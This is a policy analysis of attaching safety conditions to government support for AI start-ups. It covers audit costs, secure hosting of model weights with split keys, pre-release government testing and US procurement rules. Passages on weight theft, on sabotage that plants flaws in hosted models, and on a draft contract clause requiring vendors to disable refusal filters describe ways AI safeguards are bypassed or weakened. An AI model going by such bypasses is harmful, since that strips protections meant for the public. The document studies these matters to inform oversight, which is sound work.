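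*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates what audits would cost but calls its figures very uncertain. An audit that lasts a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer one that rests mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access for auditors could cost several million dollars a year, though the paper considers this level of auditing very difficult today. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* presents the paper alongside a new non-profit that wants to make such audits universal, so there was little incentive to exaggerate the costs.

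The largest British award of computing time, a million GPU hours, is worth about $2.6 million at £2 an hour and $1.30 to the pound. The cheapest audit would cost between 12 and 23 percent of that, and the next level of audit at least 38 percent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $1 million audit would add a third of one percent to the cost of a $300 million programme. A ministry should therefore not demand a full audit from every early-stage start-up. It would be a much smaller job for three reviewers to spend two weeks working through a list of SL2 measures.

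The same paperwork takes a larger share of staff time at a small company than at a large one. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to estimate the work that New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would require of a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At a company with 30 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, the first-year work would take 2 to 5 percent of staff time, compared with less than 0.05 percent at a company with 3,000 employees. Rinehart opposes the bill, and his estimates come from language models rather than companies. He also acknowledges that the models' wide disagreement shows how uncertain the amount of work is.

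*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. The estimate predates the final law, and the paper argues for automating compliance, so a high cost supports its case.

Prices for RAND's security levels are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that better protection of weights would need substantial investment and that some measures would take years. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that full-scale facilities at SL5, the highest level, would cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would pay for the data centre itself, since *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. The essay argues for public funding and government ownership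 of the facilities, so a start-up would not have to build one.

The Pentagon's CMMC programme is the best guide to the lower levels. Its Level 2 standard is also on RAND's SL3 list, and Level 3 adds protection against highly capable attackers. The table shows the Defense Department's estimates, as reprinted by Lazarus Alliance and Petronella Technology Group, which both publish advice for contractors on the cost of certification.

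| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3 security measures, initial cost | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 security measures, recurring cost | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

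A small company pays 89 percent as much as a larger one for Level 2 certification, but only about an eighth as much for Level 3 security measures. If these estimates are right, the objection about fixed costs is strongest for reviews and paperwork. Equipment and engineering cost less when a company has fewer computers and staff to protect. But an eighth of the cost can still be a heavy burden for a company one hundredth the size.

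The Level 1 and 2 figures leave out the cost of the safeguards themselves. DefenseScoop quotes the department's reasoning that contractors should already have paid for those, but a new AI company will not have done so. According to ADIIT's *Updated 2025 Cost Framework for CMMC Level 2 Compliance*, a draft federal rule gave a fuller estimate of about $488,000 over three years for a representative small business, including $175,700 for the initial work. On that estimate, a ministry that budgeted only for the certificate would cover about a fifth of the cost.

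The Pentagon wanted its rule to look affordable, and commenters had said its first cost estimates were too low. It says it responded by adding the cost of consultants and outsourced computer services (Department of Defense, 2024). The figures are still forecasts rather than actual costs.

### Small firms under comparable rules

The defence rule affected many small companies. In an average year, 31,338 companies won contracts with the relevant security clause, and 75 percent of them were small. The Pentagon expected about 57,000 small companies to need outside certification at Level 2. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, responded to the proposed rule with a letter about their concerns.

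These numbers measure how many companies the rule could affect, not how many would leave the defence market. The Pentagon suspended outside certification so early that there has been little chance to observe departures. It did so mainly because of the cost to small firms, which shows that this objection can stop a safety condition even without evidence of departures.

In the FedRAMP scheme for cloud services, uncertainty about the cost has been a problem in itself. GAO reported in January 2024 that estimates from agencies and cloud companies ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. One reason was that the White House budget office had not told them which costs to record. In an interview with Federal News Network, GAO said this uncertainty would probably deter companies. A ministry could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what earlier recipients paid.

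Slow approval has been another complaint. ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) said that long timelines, high costs and inconsistent reviews created artificial barriers for companies that wanted to sell to the government. According to Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage*, the assessment company Coalfire analysed about 500 customer projects and found that one route to approval took about six months, 65 percent less than in 2014, which implies an earlier average of about 17 months. However, Coalfire earns money from FedRAMP assessments, and its average may miss companies that never applied. Six months would also be long enough to make the start-up in the earlier example decline its award.

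In July 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on modernising FedRAMP, partly through automation. GAO expects this to reduce the burden on agencies and cloud companies, including small businesses.

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, provides more direct evidence about competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers.

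*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It concludes that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The evidence mainly compares the periods before and after the law, so other changes at the store could explain part of the drop.

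Both studies support the claim that compliance costs can harm small companies and help large ones. They are weaker evidence about a grant condition, because companies received no money under the GDPR and could not opt out while still serving Europeans. The study of websites also shows that small suppliers can lose business because of their customers' choices. A bank choosing between two AI developers might likewise prefer the one with a long record of audits, even if both meet the same terms.

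### The argument over entrenchment

Some start-up investors believe established companies favour safety rules because the rules protect them from competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compares supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of American Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from illegal sales. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers in AI are executives who would gain from rules that keep out start-ups and open-source projects. His firm invests in start-ups, so it too has a financial interest in whether such rules are adopted.

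Supporters of the rules reply that the laws mostly exempt small companies. Briefly's *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants* reports that California's SB 53 spares the vast majority of start-ups and adds duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends an earlier version of the bill, cites experts who put the cost of a training run large enough to fall under it at high tens of millions of dollars, a sum few early-stage companies could pay.

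Investors can fairly answer that more companies will cross a fixed threshold over time, because successful start-ups grow and computing gets cheaper. But a threshold based on spending can also become too lenient as models get cheaper to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that developers in 2026 could replicate, for single-digit millions, a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. The version of New York's RAISE Act described in Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power. That version also covered smaller models derived from large ones, but a company below the spending threshold could still fall outside it.

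A ministry can't settle the dispute by copying these exemptions, because the developers it wants to support are small, and exempting them all would leave no safety conditions on its support.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's 2026 audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Their support offers a test of Andreessen's argument. Neither law requires a developer to buy an audit, whereas companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals would be expected to support duties that cost themselves little and others a lot.

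The laws could still give large developers an advantage. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set an "advanced" safety standard as well as a minimum one, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If customers and insurers came to expect audits against a demanding standard, OpenAI could afford such an audit much more easily than a company with thirty employees.

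The companies' support could therefore reflect sincere concern, a wish for public trust, a preference for mild rules over strict ones, or a hope of gaining an advantage. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and leaves most start-ups alone, so this endorsement is hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals. OpenAI gave SB 53 qualified support, calling it a path towards harmonisation with the federal government "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Whether either company opposed an exemption for small developers in a law that made audits compulsory would reveal more about its motives.

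### When the least careful developers decline

A condition may attract the companies that least need it. If a ministry offers $15 million to any start-up with $20 million worth of safeguards, a careful start-up that already has $15 million worth must spend another $5 million, so it gains $10 million by accepting. A careless start-up with no safeguards would have to spend the full $20 million and would lose $5 million, so it declines and raises private money instead. This is a form of adverse selection, in which the terms of an offer attract the wrong mix of applicants.

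Everyone in the programme then meets the conditions, but the main risk remains outside it. If the careful start-up's annual risk of theft falls from 4 to 2 percent while the careless one's stays at 10 percent, the chance that at least one model is stolen falls only from 13.6 to 11.8 percent. If the careless start-up had also joined and halved its risk to 5 percent, the chance would have fallen to 6.9 percent.

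Raising the ministry's offer to $22 million would leave the careless start-up $2 million better off. But the careful one would then gain $17 million, and the ministry would spend $44 million instead of $15 million. Paying more only to careless companies would be cheaper, but it would reward neglect and give future applicants a reason to postpone safeguards.

Start-ups that can easily find private investors are the most likely to refuse public support that comes with conditions. Some developers are also hard to reach through government purchasing rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that not every frontier developer sells to government, and some, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritise releasing products.

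This is a reason to combine the conditions with a law that covers everyone above some level of risk, not to drop them. Without the conditions, the ministry would also be paying the careless start-up to grow. The ministry should ask companies why they declined, since objecting to a six-month wait is a different problem from refusing to secure model weights.

### Reducing the burden

A ministry can scale the duties to the developer's size, as SB 53 does. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version of the bill that required any frontier developer to report critical incidents within 15 days, while the law's costlier duties fall on large companies. Reporting costs little unless something goes wrong, so it makes sense to require it from even the smallest recipient. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, so staff and revenue should not be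 the only triggers for the costlier duties.

Grace periods give small companies time to comply. *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the Pentagon chose to phase in CMMC partly to limit the financial impact on small firms. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), a company can also win a contract during the 180 days that CMMC allows for closing the last gaps. But the department refused to give new bidders a later start. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement so that the supply of AI auditors could grow.

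A grace period prolongs a developer's exposure to risk. If a start-up with unprotected weights has a 10 percent annual chance of theft, a 180-day extension exposes it to a risk of about 5 percent. Extra time is therefore suitable for an audit report or a polished safety framework, but not for securing valuable weights. The start-up can use the months before the main training run to prepare that security.

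Another remedy is to pay for compliance separately from the award. With a budget of $300 million, a ministry could give ten start-ups $30 million each, of which each would spend $20 million on safeguards. If the ministry paid for the safeguards separately, each start-up would cost it $50 million, and the budget would cover only six. Those six would have more money for their models, but the other four would get nothing. Start-ups would also have less reason to look for cheaper safeguards, so the ministry would need to cap the payments. Shared public testing or hosting could lower the total cost.

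The government could also offer something other than cash. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart suggests giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations if they reach a certain security level. But someone still has to pay for the cheaper power, and exemptions from building rules may harm the neighbours. These rewards also mainly help companies that build their own data centres. Money alone may not make the strictest security practical. Thiergart warns that the extreme compartmentalisation of information common in US government programmes would slow AI companies prohibitively.

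Finally, several agencies can accept the same audit. A start-up with three public awards would save $600,000 if it needed one $300,000 audit instead of three. CMMC does this by posting each assessment in a database that contracting officials can check, so a company does not need a new one for every contract. Agencies would have to agree on common terms first, which can be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that even two similar state laws set different deadlines for reporting an incident, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

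When agencies share one audit, they also lose the chance that a second auditor will find what the first one missed. If each auditor misses a given weakness 20 percent of the time, two independent auditors both miss it 4 percent of the time. Agencies could keep some of that protection by sharing the main audit and paying for a second, smaller check of the systems that hold the weights.

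## Giving new developers secure facilities and safety testing instead of money

A ministry that pays a start-up $20 million to build a secure network has to check that the start-up built it. It could instead let the start-up train its model in a data centre that already has a secure network. This is in-kind support, meaning a service or facility rather than money. It removes some of the checking, because if the start-up can't take its model weights out of the building, the ministry doesn't have to check whether staff store them on laptops. The ministry could also have a public laboratory run the safety tests.

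A shared facility can let the same budget fund more start-ups. The ministry in the previous section could fund only six start-ups with $300 million when it paid for each one's safeguards separately. If it instead spent $60 million on one facility to protect all the models, the remaining $240 million would give eight start-ups $30 million each. But the facility can't stop employees from telling a competitor how a model works.

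### Special Compute Zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP) set out the best-known version of this bargain in early 2025. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes that the US government choose areas where companies could quickly build AI data centres that use at least 5 gigawatts of power. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the most capable state hackers.

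Faster permits are the main reward, and a better inducement than the cheaper power that Thiergart suggested, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. IFP estimates that an H100 chip and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year, and that the chip's electricity costs about $550. Halving the electricity price would cut the total by only about 2 percent. But a new transmission line takes ten years on average, so a company might accept strict security terms to get power sooner.

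IFP would base the security terms on existing standards, including CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High. It concedes that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it wants the government to help directly. Intelligence agencies would advise operators on threats, screen staff, protect chip shipments and try to break into the data centres to find weaknesses. A start-up could not buy most of this help from a private company.

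The zones are designed for leading companies. On IFP's assumptions, 1,000 H100s use about 0.7 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster could supply about 7,000 start-ups with 1,000 H100s each. A new entrant would benefit only if the operator had to reserve some space for small tenants.

In its response to the government's 2025 request for ideas on AI policy, IFP also proposed piloting a single highly secure data centre, which would suit a start-up better. The government already has secure data centres for classified work, but IFP says they were not designed for the performance and scale that AI needs.

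NIST has begun work on standards for such a facility. In July 2026 it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps in protection and makes basic recommendations.

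The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains why ordinary security standards suit AI data centers poorly. Monitoring that works in an office network may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and shutting down machines to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones submission* proposes an EU regulation that would require every member state to set up such zones. A ministry that wanted to offer secure hosting soon would probably have to rent space from a cloud provider and pay for the extra protection.

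### One training run in a secure facility

Suppose a start-up trains a model on 1,000 chips in a facility that a private operator runs for the ministry. The start-up can bring in code and data after a security scan, but the facility limits what goes out. The start-up's researchers can run, change and test the model through a remote connection, but they can't download the weights.

The facility encrypts every saved copy of the model. The start-up holds half of the key and an independent custodian, such as a public testing body, holds the other half, so the operator has neither. Chips running approved software receive the complete key automatically, and no one sees it. Taking a copy out of the building requires the consent of both the start-up and the custodian.

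If each half has a 5 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance of a thief getting both that year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so a dishonest technician might be able to read them from a chip's memory. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, is meant to prevent this. IFP said in 2025 that confidential computing was available for single racks of Nvidia's latest chips but not yet robust enough for whole clusters. A run on 1,000 chips needs many racks, so the facility would still have to vet its technicians and make them work in pairs.

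After training, the start-up wants to sell access to the model. If it sends customers a million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each, it sends out 2 gigabytes a day. The facility can limit its outgoing connection to that amount, and even a thief who used all of it would need 100 days to copy a 200-gigabyte model. But IFP expects companies to serve models from data centres closer to their customers. If the start-up does this, the model needs the same protection at each new site.

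If the start-up wanted to leave, the facility could send an encrypted copy of the weights to another approved host once the start-up and the custodian agreed. The custodian would then destroy its half of the old key so that nobody could read any copy left behind. If the start-up went bankrupt, its creditors would get only its half of the key and could not take the weights without the custodian's consent.

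A start-up can leave a facility only if another approved host exists. If none does, the operator could double its prices and the start-up would have to pay. The ministry should therefore fix prices and exit terms before the start-up moves in.

### Testing as a public service

UK AISI's Inspect software, which runs evaluations, is open source, so any start-up can use it for free. The software doesn't provide expertise, though, and some tests have to stay secret because a developer could train its model on the answers. The institute's staff would need to run those tests themselves.

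UK AISI tests leading models before release, but only if their developers agree. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. However, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic did not let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing.

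Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models before sharing them with UK AISI. A senior official said this was because "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The Trump administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A British ministry cannot control such decisions, but it can make UK AISI's early access to a British start-up's models a condition of any award to that start-up.

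In the United States, CAISI has agreements with five developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it made the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says the three agreements made in May 2026 allow tests before and after release. Developers may also provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets CAISI measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed.

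xAI is the only recent entrant among these five companies, and it is far richer than a typical grant applicant. CAISI did not need an agreement to test the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but testing weights after they are published is too late to affect their release. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published how long its tests of newer developers' models took. A ministry that promises a start-up free testing should therefore ask the testing body to commit to a deadline.

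### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It creates a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency decides by comparing the model's performance on classified tests with a threshold.

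If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after the partner phase, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

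BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Each month of delay cost the start-up in the previous section $2 million, so a 14-day wait would cost it about $0.9 million, 30 days $2 million and 90 days $6 million. The start-up could reduce the loss by preparing its launch during the tests.

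The White House finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know. The test questions have to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide how a company applies or what it has to submit, and a start-up outside the group can't prepare without that information.

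The review also leaves out two things a ministry would want to know about a start-up. The classified tests cover hacking but not biological weapons. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that these were exempt in August and that officials were considering whether to include them.

### Why the state might pay

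A test suite is expensive to build and much cheaper to reuse. If a suite costs $1 million to build and $50,000 to run on each model, 20 start-ups that each built their own would spend $21 million. A public body could build one suite and test all 20 models for $2 million. The real saving would be smaller because the public body would have to replace parts of the suite regularly, as developers might learn what is in it and software companies fix the flaws its tests rely on.

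Start-ups also tend to buy too little security, because a stolen model harms many people besides its owner. If a safeguard costs c and lowers the annual chance of theft by Δp, a developer that considers only its own loss, L, buys it when

Δp × L > c

The public is better off if the developer buys it whenever

Δp × (L + H) > c

where H is the harm to everyone else. Suppose that a $2 million safeguard lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the start-up $5 million and everyone else $95 million. The safeguard saves the start-up an average of only $250,000 a year, so it won't buy it. But it saves society as a whole $5 million. IFP adds that competition makes this worse, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its rivals.

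The ministry could deal with the harm to others by requiring the start-up to buy the safeguard. Supplying the safeguard directly makes more sense when one purchase can protect many companies, or when only the state has what they need. For example, IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that governments collect information about security incidents and share declassified intelligence with companies. Information from a break-in at one start-up could then help others stop the same attackers.

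### When a shared host fails

If one facility holds ten companies' models, a single break-in exposes all of them to theft. The table is based on assumed annual theft risks of 5 percent for each start-up that protects its own models and 1 percent for a professional host, with all break-ins independent of each other.

| | Chance that at least one model is stolen | Expected number stolen | Chance that all ten are stolen |
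|---|---|---|---|
| Ten start-ups on their own | 40% | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| One host with all ten | 1% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two hosts with five each | 2% | 0.1 | 0.01% |

If one stolen model is enough to cause a disaster, sharing is much safer. The single host's annual risk would have to exceed 40 percent to be worse than that of the ten separate companies. But the 1 percent figure may be optimistic, because a foreign intelligence service might ignore a start-up with a mediocre model but assign its best hackers to a building that holds ten models.

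Sabotage could cause more damage than theft. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that attackers who obtain a model can create vulnerabilities in it and bias its outputs. Someone who controlled the host could plant the same flaw in all ten models. The ministry would then lose the diversity it was paying for. A hospital that kept a second developer's system in reserve would find that both had failed, although the developers had used different data and methods.

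Using two hosts with different operators limits this danger, but less so if both use the same chips and security software. If each host has a 1 percent chance of a break-in and the correlation between break-ins is 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.5 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the break-ins were independent. Each start-up could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights somewhere else to detect changes to the finished model, though this wouldn't reveal a flaw that an attacker planted during training. A second host would also reduce the savings from sharing.

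### Government access to private models

Secure hosting gives the state a way to inspect a private company's model, or to lock the company out of it. Early testing creates a similar problem, because the NSA may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, and a developer could reasonably worry about what happens to the model after the 30 days.

The June order provides for confidentiality, intellectual property protection, and limits on use and disclosure. Those terms protect a developer from leaks, but the government still has considerable influence over who gets early access to the developer's model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no explicit public criteria for trusted partners, and proposes that NIST publish some. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed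 it, so no outside expert can catch the agency's errors.

The split key gives a start-up some protection because neither the operator nor the custodian can copy the weights on its own. But the ministry could still order the operator to switch off the chips. That power makes safety conditions easy to enforce, but a minister could also use it to punish a company for criticising the government. The contract should list the grounds for a shutdown and let the start-up appeal quickly to someone outside the ministry.

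The tester's independence matters too. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that CAISI, whose new name includes "Super Intelligence", had no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties might bring it more money and attention.

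### When a test becomes a badge

A start-up that has been through a government test may advertise it as proof of safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that his company had submitted Astra for the US review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results. Customers can therefore learn that a model was reviewed without learning the results.

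Even a full report would prove less than customers might assume. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Results also go out of date. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four AI platforms GAO covertly tested gave investigators information usable in an attack, and that GAO agreed the tests captured only one point in time.

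A ministry can reduce the risk by publishing a short statement of what the laboratory tested, which version it used and when the result expires. It could also forbid the start-up to call the test an approval. CAISI can't easily do its part now. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and it had not resumed them in November.

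### Too few testers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee costs $250,000, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Hiring may be slow even with more money. The US Tech Force, a programme that recruits technical staff for the government, had hired only ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

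If one team needs 30 days per model, it can test about 12 models a year. A ministry supporting 50 start-ups would need five teams even if each start-up released only one model a year. The shortage of testers is also a reason to share them, because 50 companies hiring three each would need 150.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Until a ministry has enough testers, it could have them assess the models nearest the frontier first and let early-stage start-ups test their own models with free software. The testers could then repeat a few of those tests to check the start-ups' reported results.

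## Safety terms in US federal AI purchasing since 2023

Governments can attach safety conditions to purchase contracts as well as grants. The US government has changed its terms for buying AI several times since 2023, so its record gives some idea of how long such conditions last. The president signs an executive order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues a memorandum telling agencies how to carry it out, and officials then write contract clauses. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that OMB's memoranda govern agencies, and that binding a private contractor typically takes a further acquisition rule. A strict memorandum may therefore have no effect on a developer until officials write the contract clause.

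### The 2023 order and the 2024 memoranda

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closer than any later purchasing rule to dealing with stolen weights and dangerous models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government how it protected the weights and report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or look for dangerous abilities.

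This was only a duty to report, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately. The duty also covered every developer above the threshold, whether or not it sold to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Two OMB memoranda in 2024 covered the government's own AI. M-24-10, on using AI, required agencies to test any system that could affect people's rights or safety before use, assess its impact, keep monitoring it and let people intervene. Under M-24-18, on buying AI, agencies had to make sure that vendors of these systems assessed risks and ran adversarial tests, according to *Accelerating AI in the US Government* (Goodman, 2025). Vendors of generative AI also had to provide information about their training data, computing power and evaluations, and to mark synthetic content that might deceive people.

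Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, calls the idea behind M-24-18 "procurement as policy". If every company that wants federal business has to test its product, testing may become normal for other customers too.

M-24-10 and M-24-18 put duties on different organisations. If a veterans' hospital bought a system that ranks patients by urgency, M-24-10 would have the hospital check whether the system ranked the hospital's patients correctly. Under M-24-18, the hospital's contract would also require the vendor to run tests. Neither set of tests would necessarily show whether someone could use the underlying model to help write malware, or whether a thief could copy the model.

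### What OMB kept and dropped in April 2025

The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025, with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchase. The table combines the comparisons by Brookings and Goodman.

| Duty | Who has to act | Change in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test high-stakes systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and let people intervene | Agency | Kept, under the single label "high-impact AI" |
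| Appoint a chief AI officer | Agency | Kept, but with more emphasis on buying AI quickly |
| Publish any waiver of these rules | Agency | Added |
| Follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks | Agency | Dropped |
| Carry out continuing risk assessments and adversarial tests | Vendor, through its contract | Mostly dropped, though vendors of high-impact AI still face some transparency and assessment terms |
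| Mark generated content and disclose training data and evaluations | Vendor, through its contract | Dropped |
| Get consent before training commercial models on non-public government data | Vendor, through its contract | Added |
| Favour AI made in the United States | Agency | Strengthened |

Brookings finds the continuity between the two administrations "more striking than the change", while Goodman writes that the new purchasing memorandum "all but erases" the old one. They disagree partly because they rely on different documents. Brookings bases its finding about testing on M-25-21, which gave agencies until April 2026 to bring their high-impact systems into compliance or shut them down. Goodman compares the two purchasing memoranda, and the new one omits the vendor's tests.

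Both readings can be right, because an agency must still test a high-impact system, but OMB no longer tells it to make the vendor test it. Brookings also sees continuity in the purchasing rules, since both versions promote competition and attention to risk. But these general aims leave each agency to decide what to ask of a vendor, so Goodman's reading is the better guide to what a developer has to do.

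Neither analysis describes a duty in the four memoranda to protect a developer's model weights or test for dangerous capabilities. The adversarial tests under M-24-18 came closest, since an agency could have asked for them to include a hacking test. The new memoranda are further from such a duty because they define high-impact AI by how an agency uses it. The label applies when a system's output is "the primary basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, access to services or safety. A model that could help build a weapon would not qualify if an agency used it only to summarise meetings.

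An agency can find out whether a system works in its own offices, but it can't easily find out what else the model can do or how the developer stores it. OMB left most of the testing to agencies, so it left these two questions to the developer. The June 2026 order on models with advanced hacking abilities offers a government test, but developers don't have to take part.

### The "unbiased AI" requirements

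In April 2025, Goodman saw "very little interest" at the new OMB in using procurement to make policy. That July, the president issued an order that used federal purchasing to influence how companies train their models. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the order was meant to stop the government from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB followed in December with guidance, M-26-04, that imposed documentation and disclosure duties on contractors.

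A later draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first required a system to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second required it to be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", for which the draft's example was diversity, equity and inclusion.

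A ministry could roughly test the first principle by asking a model questions with known answers and counting the errors. The second is much harder to test because people disagree about which answers are ideological. For example, a developer could describe training its model to avoid insulting ethnic groups as a safety measure, while an official could call the same training dogma.

OMB nevertheless gave these requirements unusually strong backing. M-26-04 describes compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment", and a legal commentary on Mondaq argues that this wording could expose contractors that break the principles to claims under the False Claims Act. But the requirements do not oblige companies to secure their model weights.

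### Three versions of one contract clause

GSA turned the requirements into contract language in 2026. It published a first draft on 6 March and, after heavy criticism, extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It published a second draft on 17 June and the final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October.

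The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a vendor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under its terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft would not have required the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights.

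A government laboratory developing a vaccine might ask a model about growing dangerous viruses. If the vendor's filter blocked the question, the draft, on a plain reading, would have required the vendor to switch the filter off for the laboratory. The vendor would not have had to change a model that refused because of its training. The draft would therefore have most restricted safeguards outside the model, such as filters and usage rules, which are also the easiest to adjust for a trusted customer.

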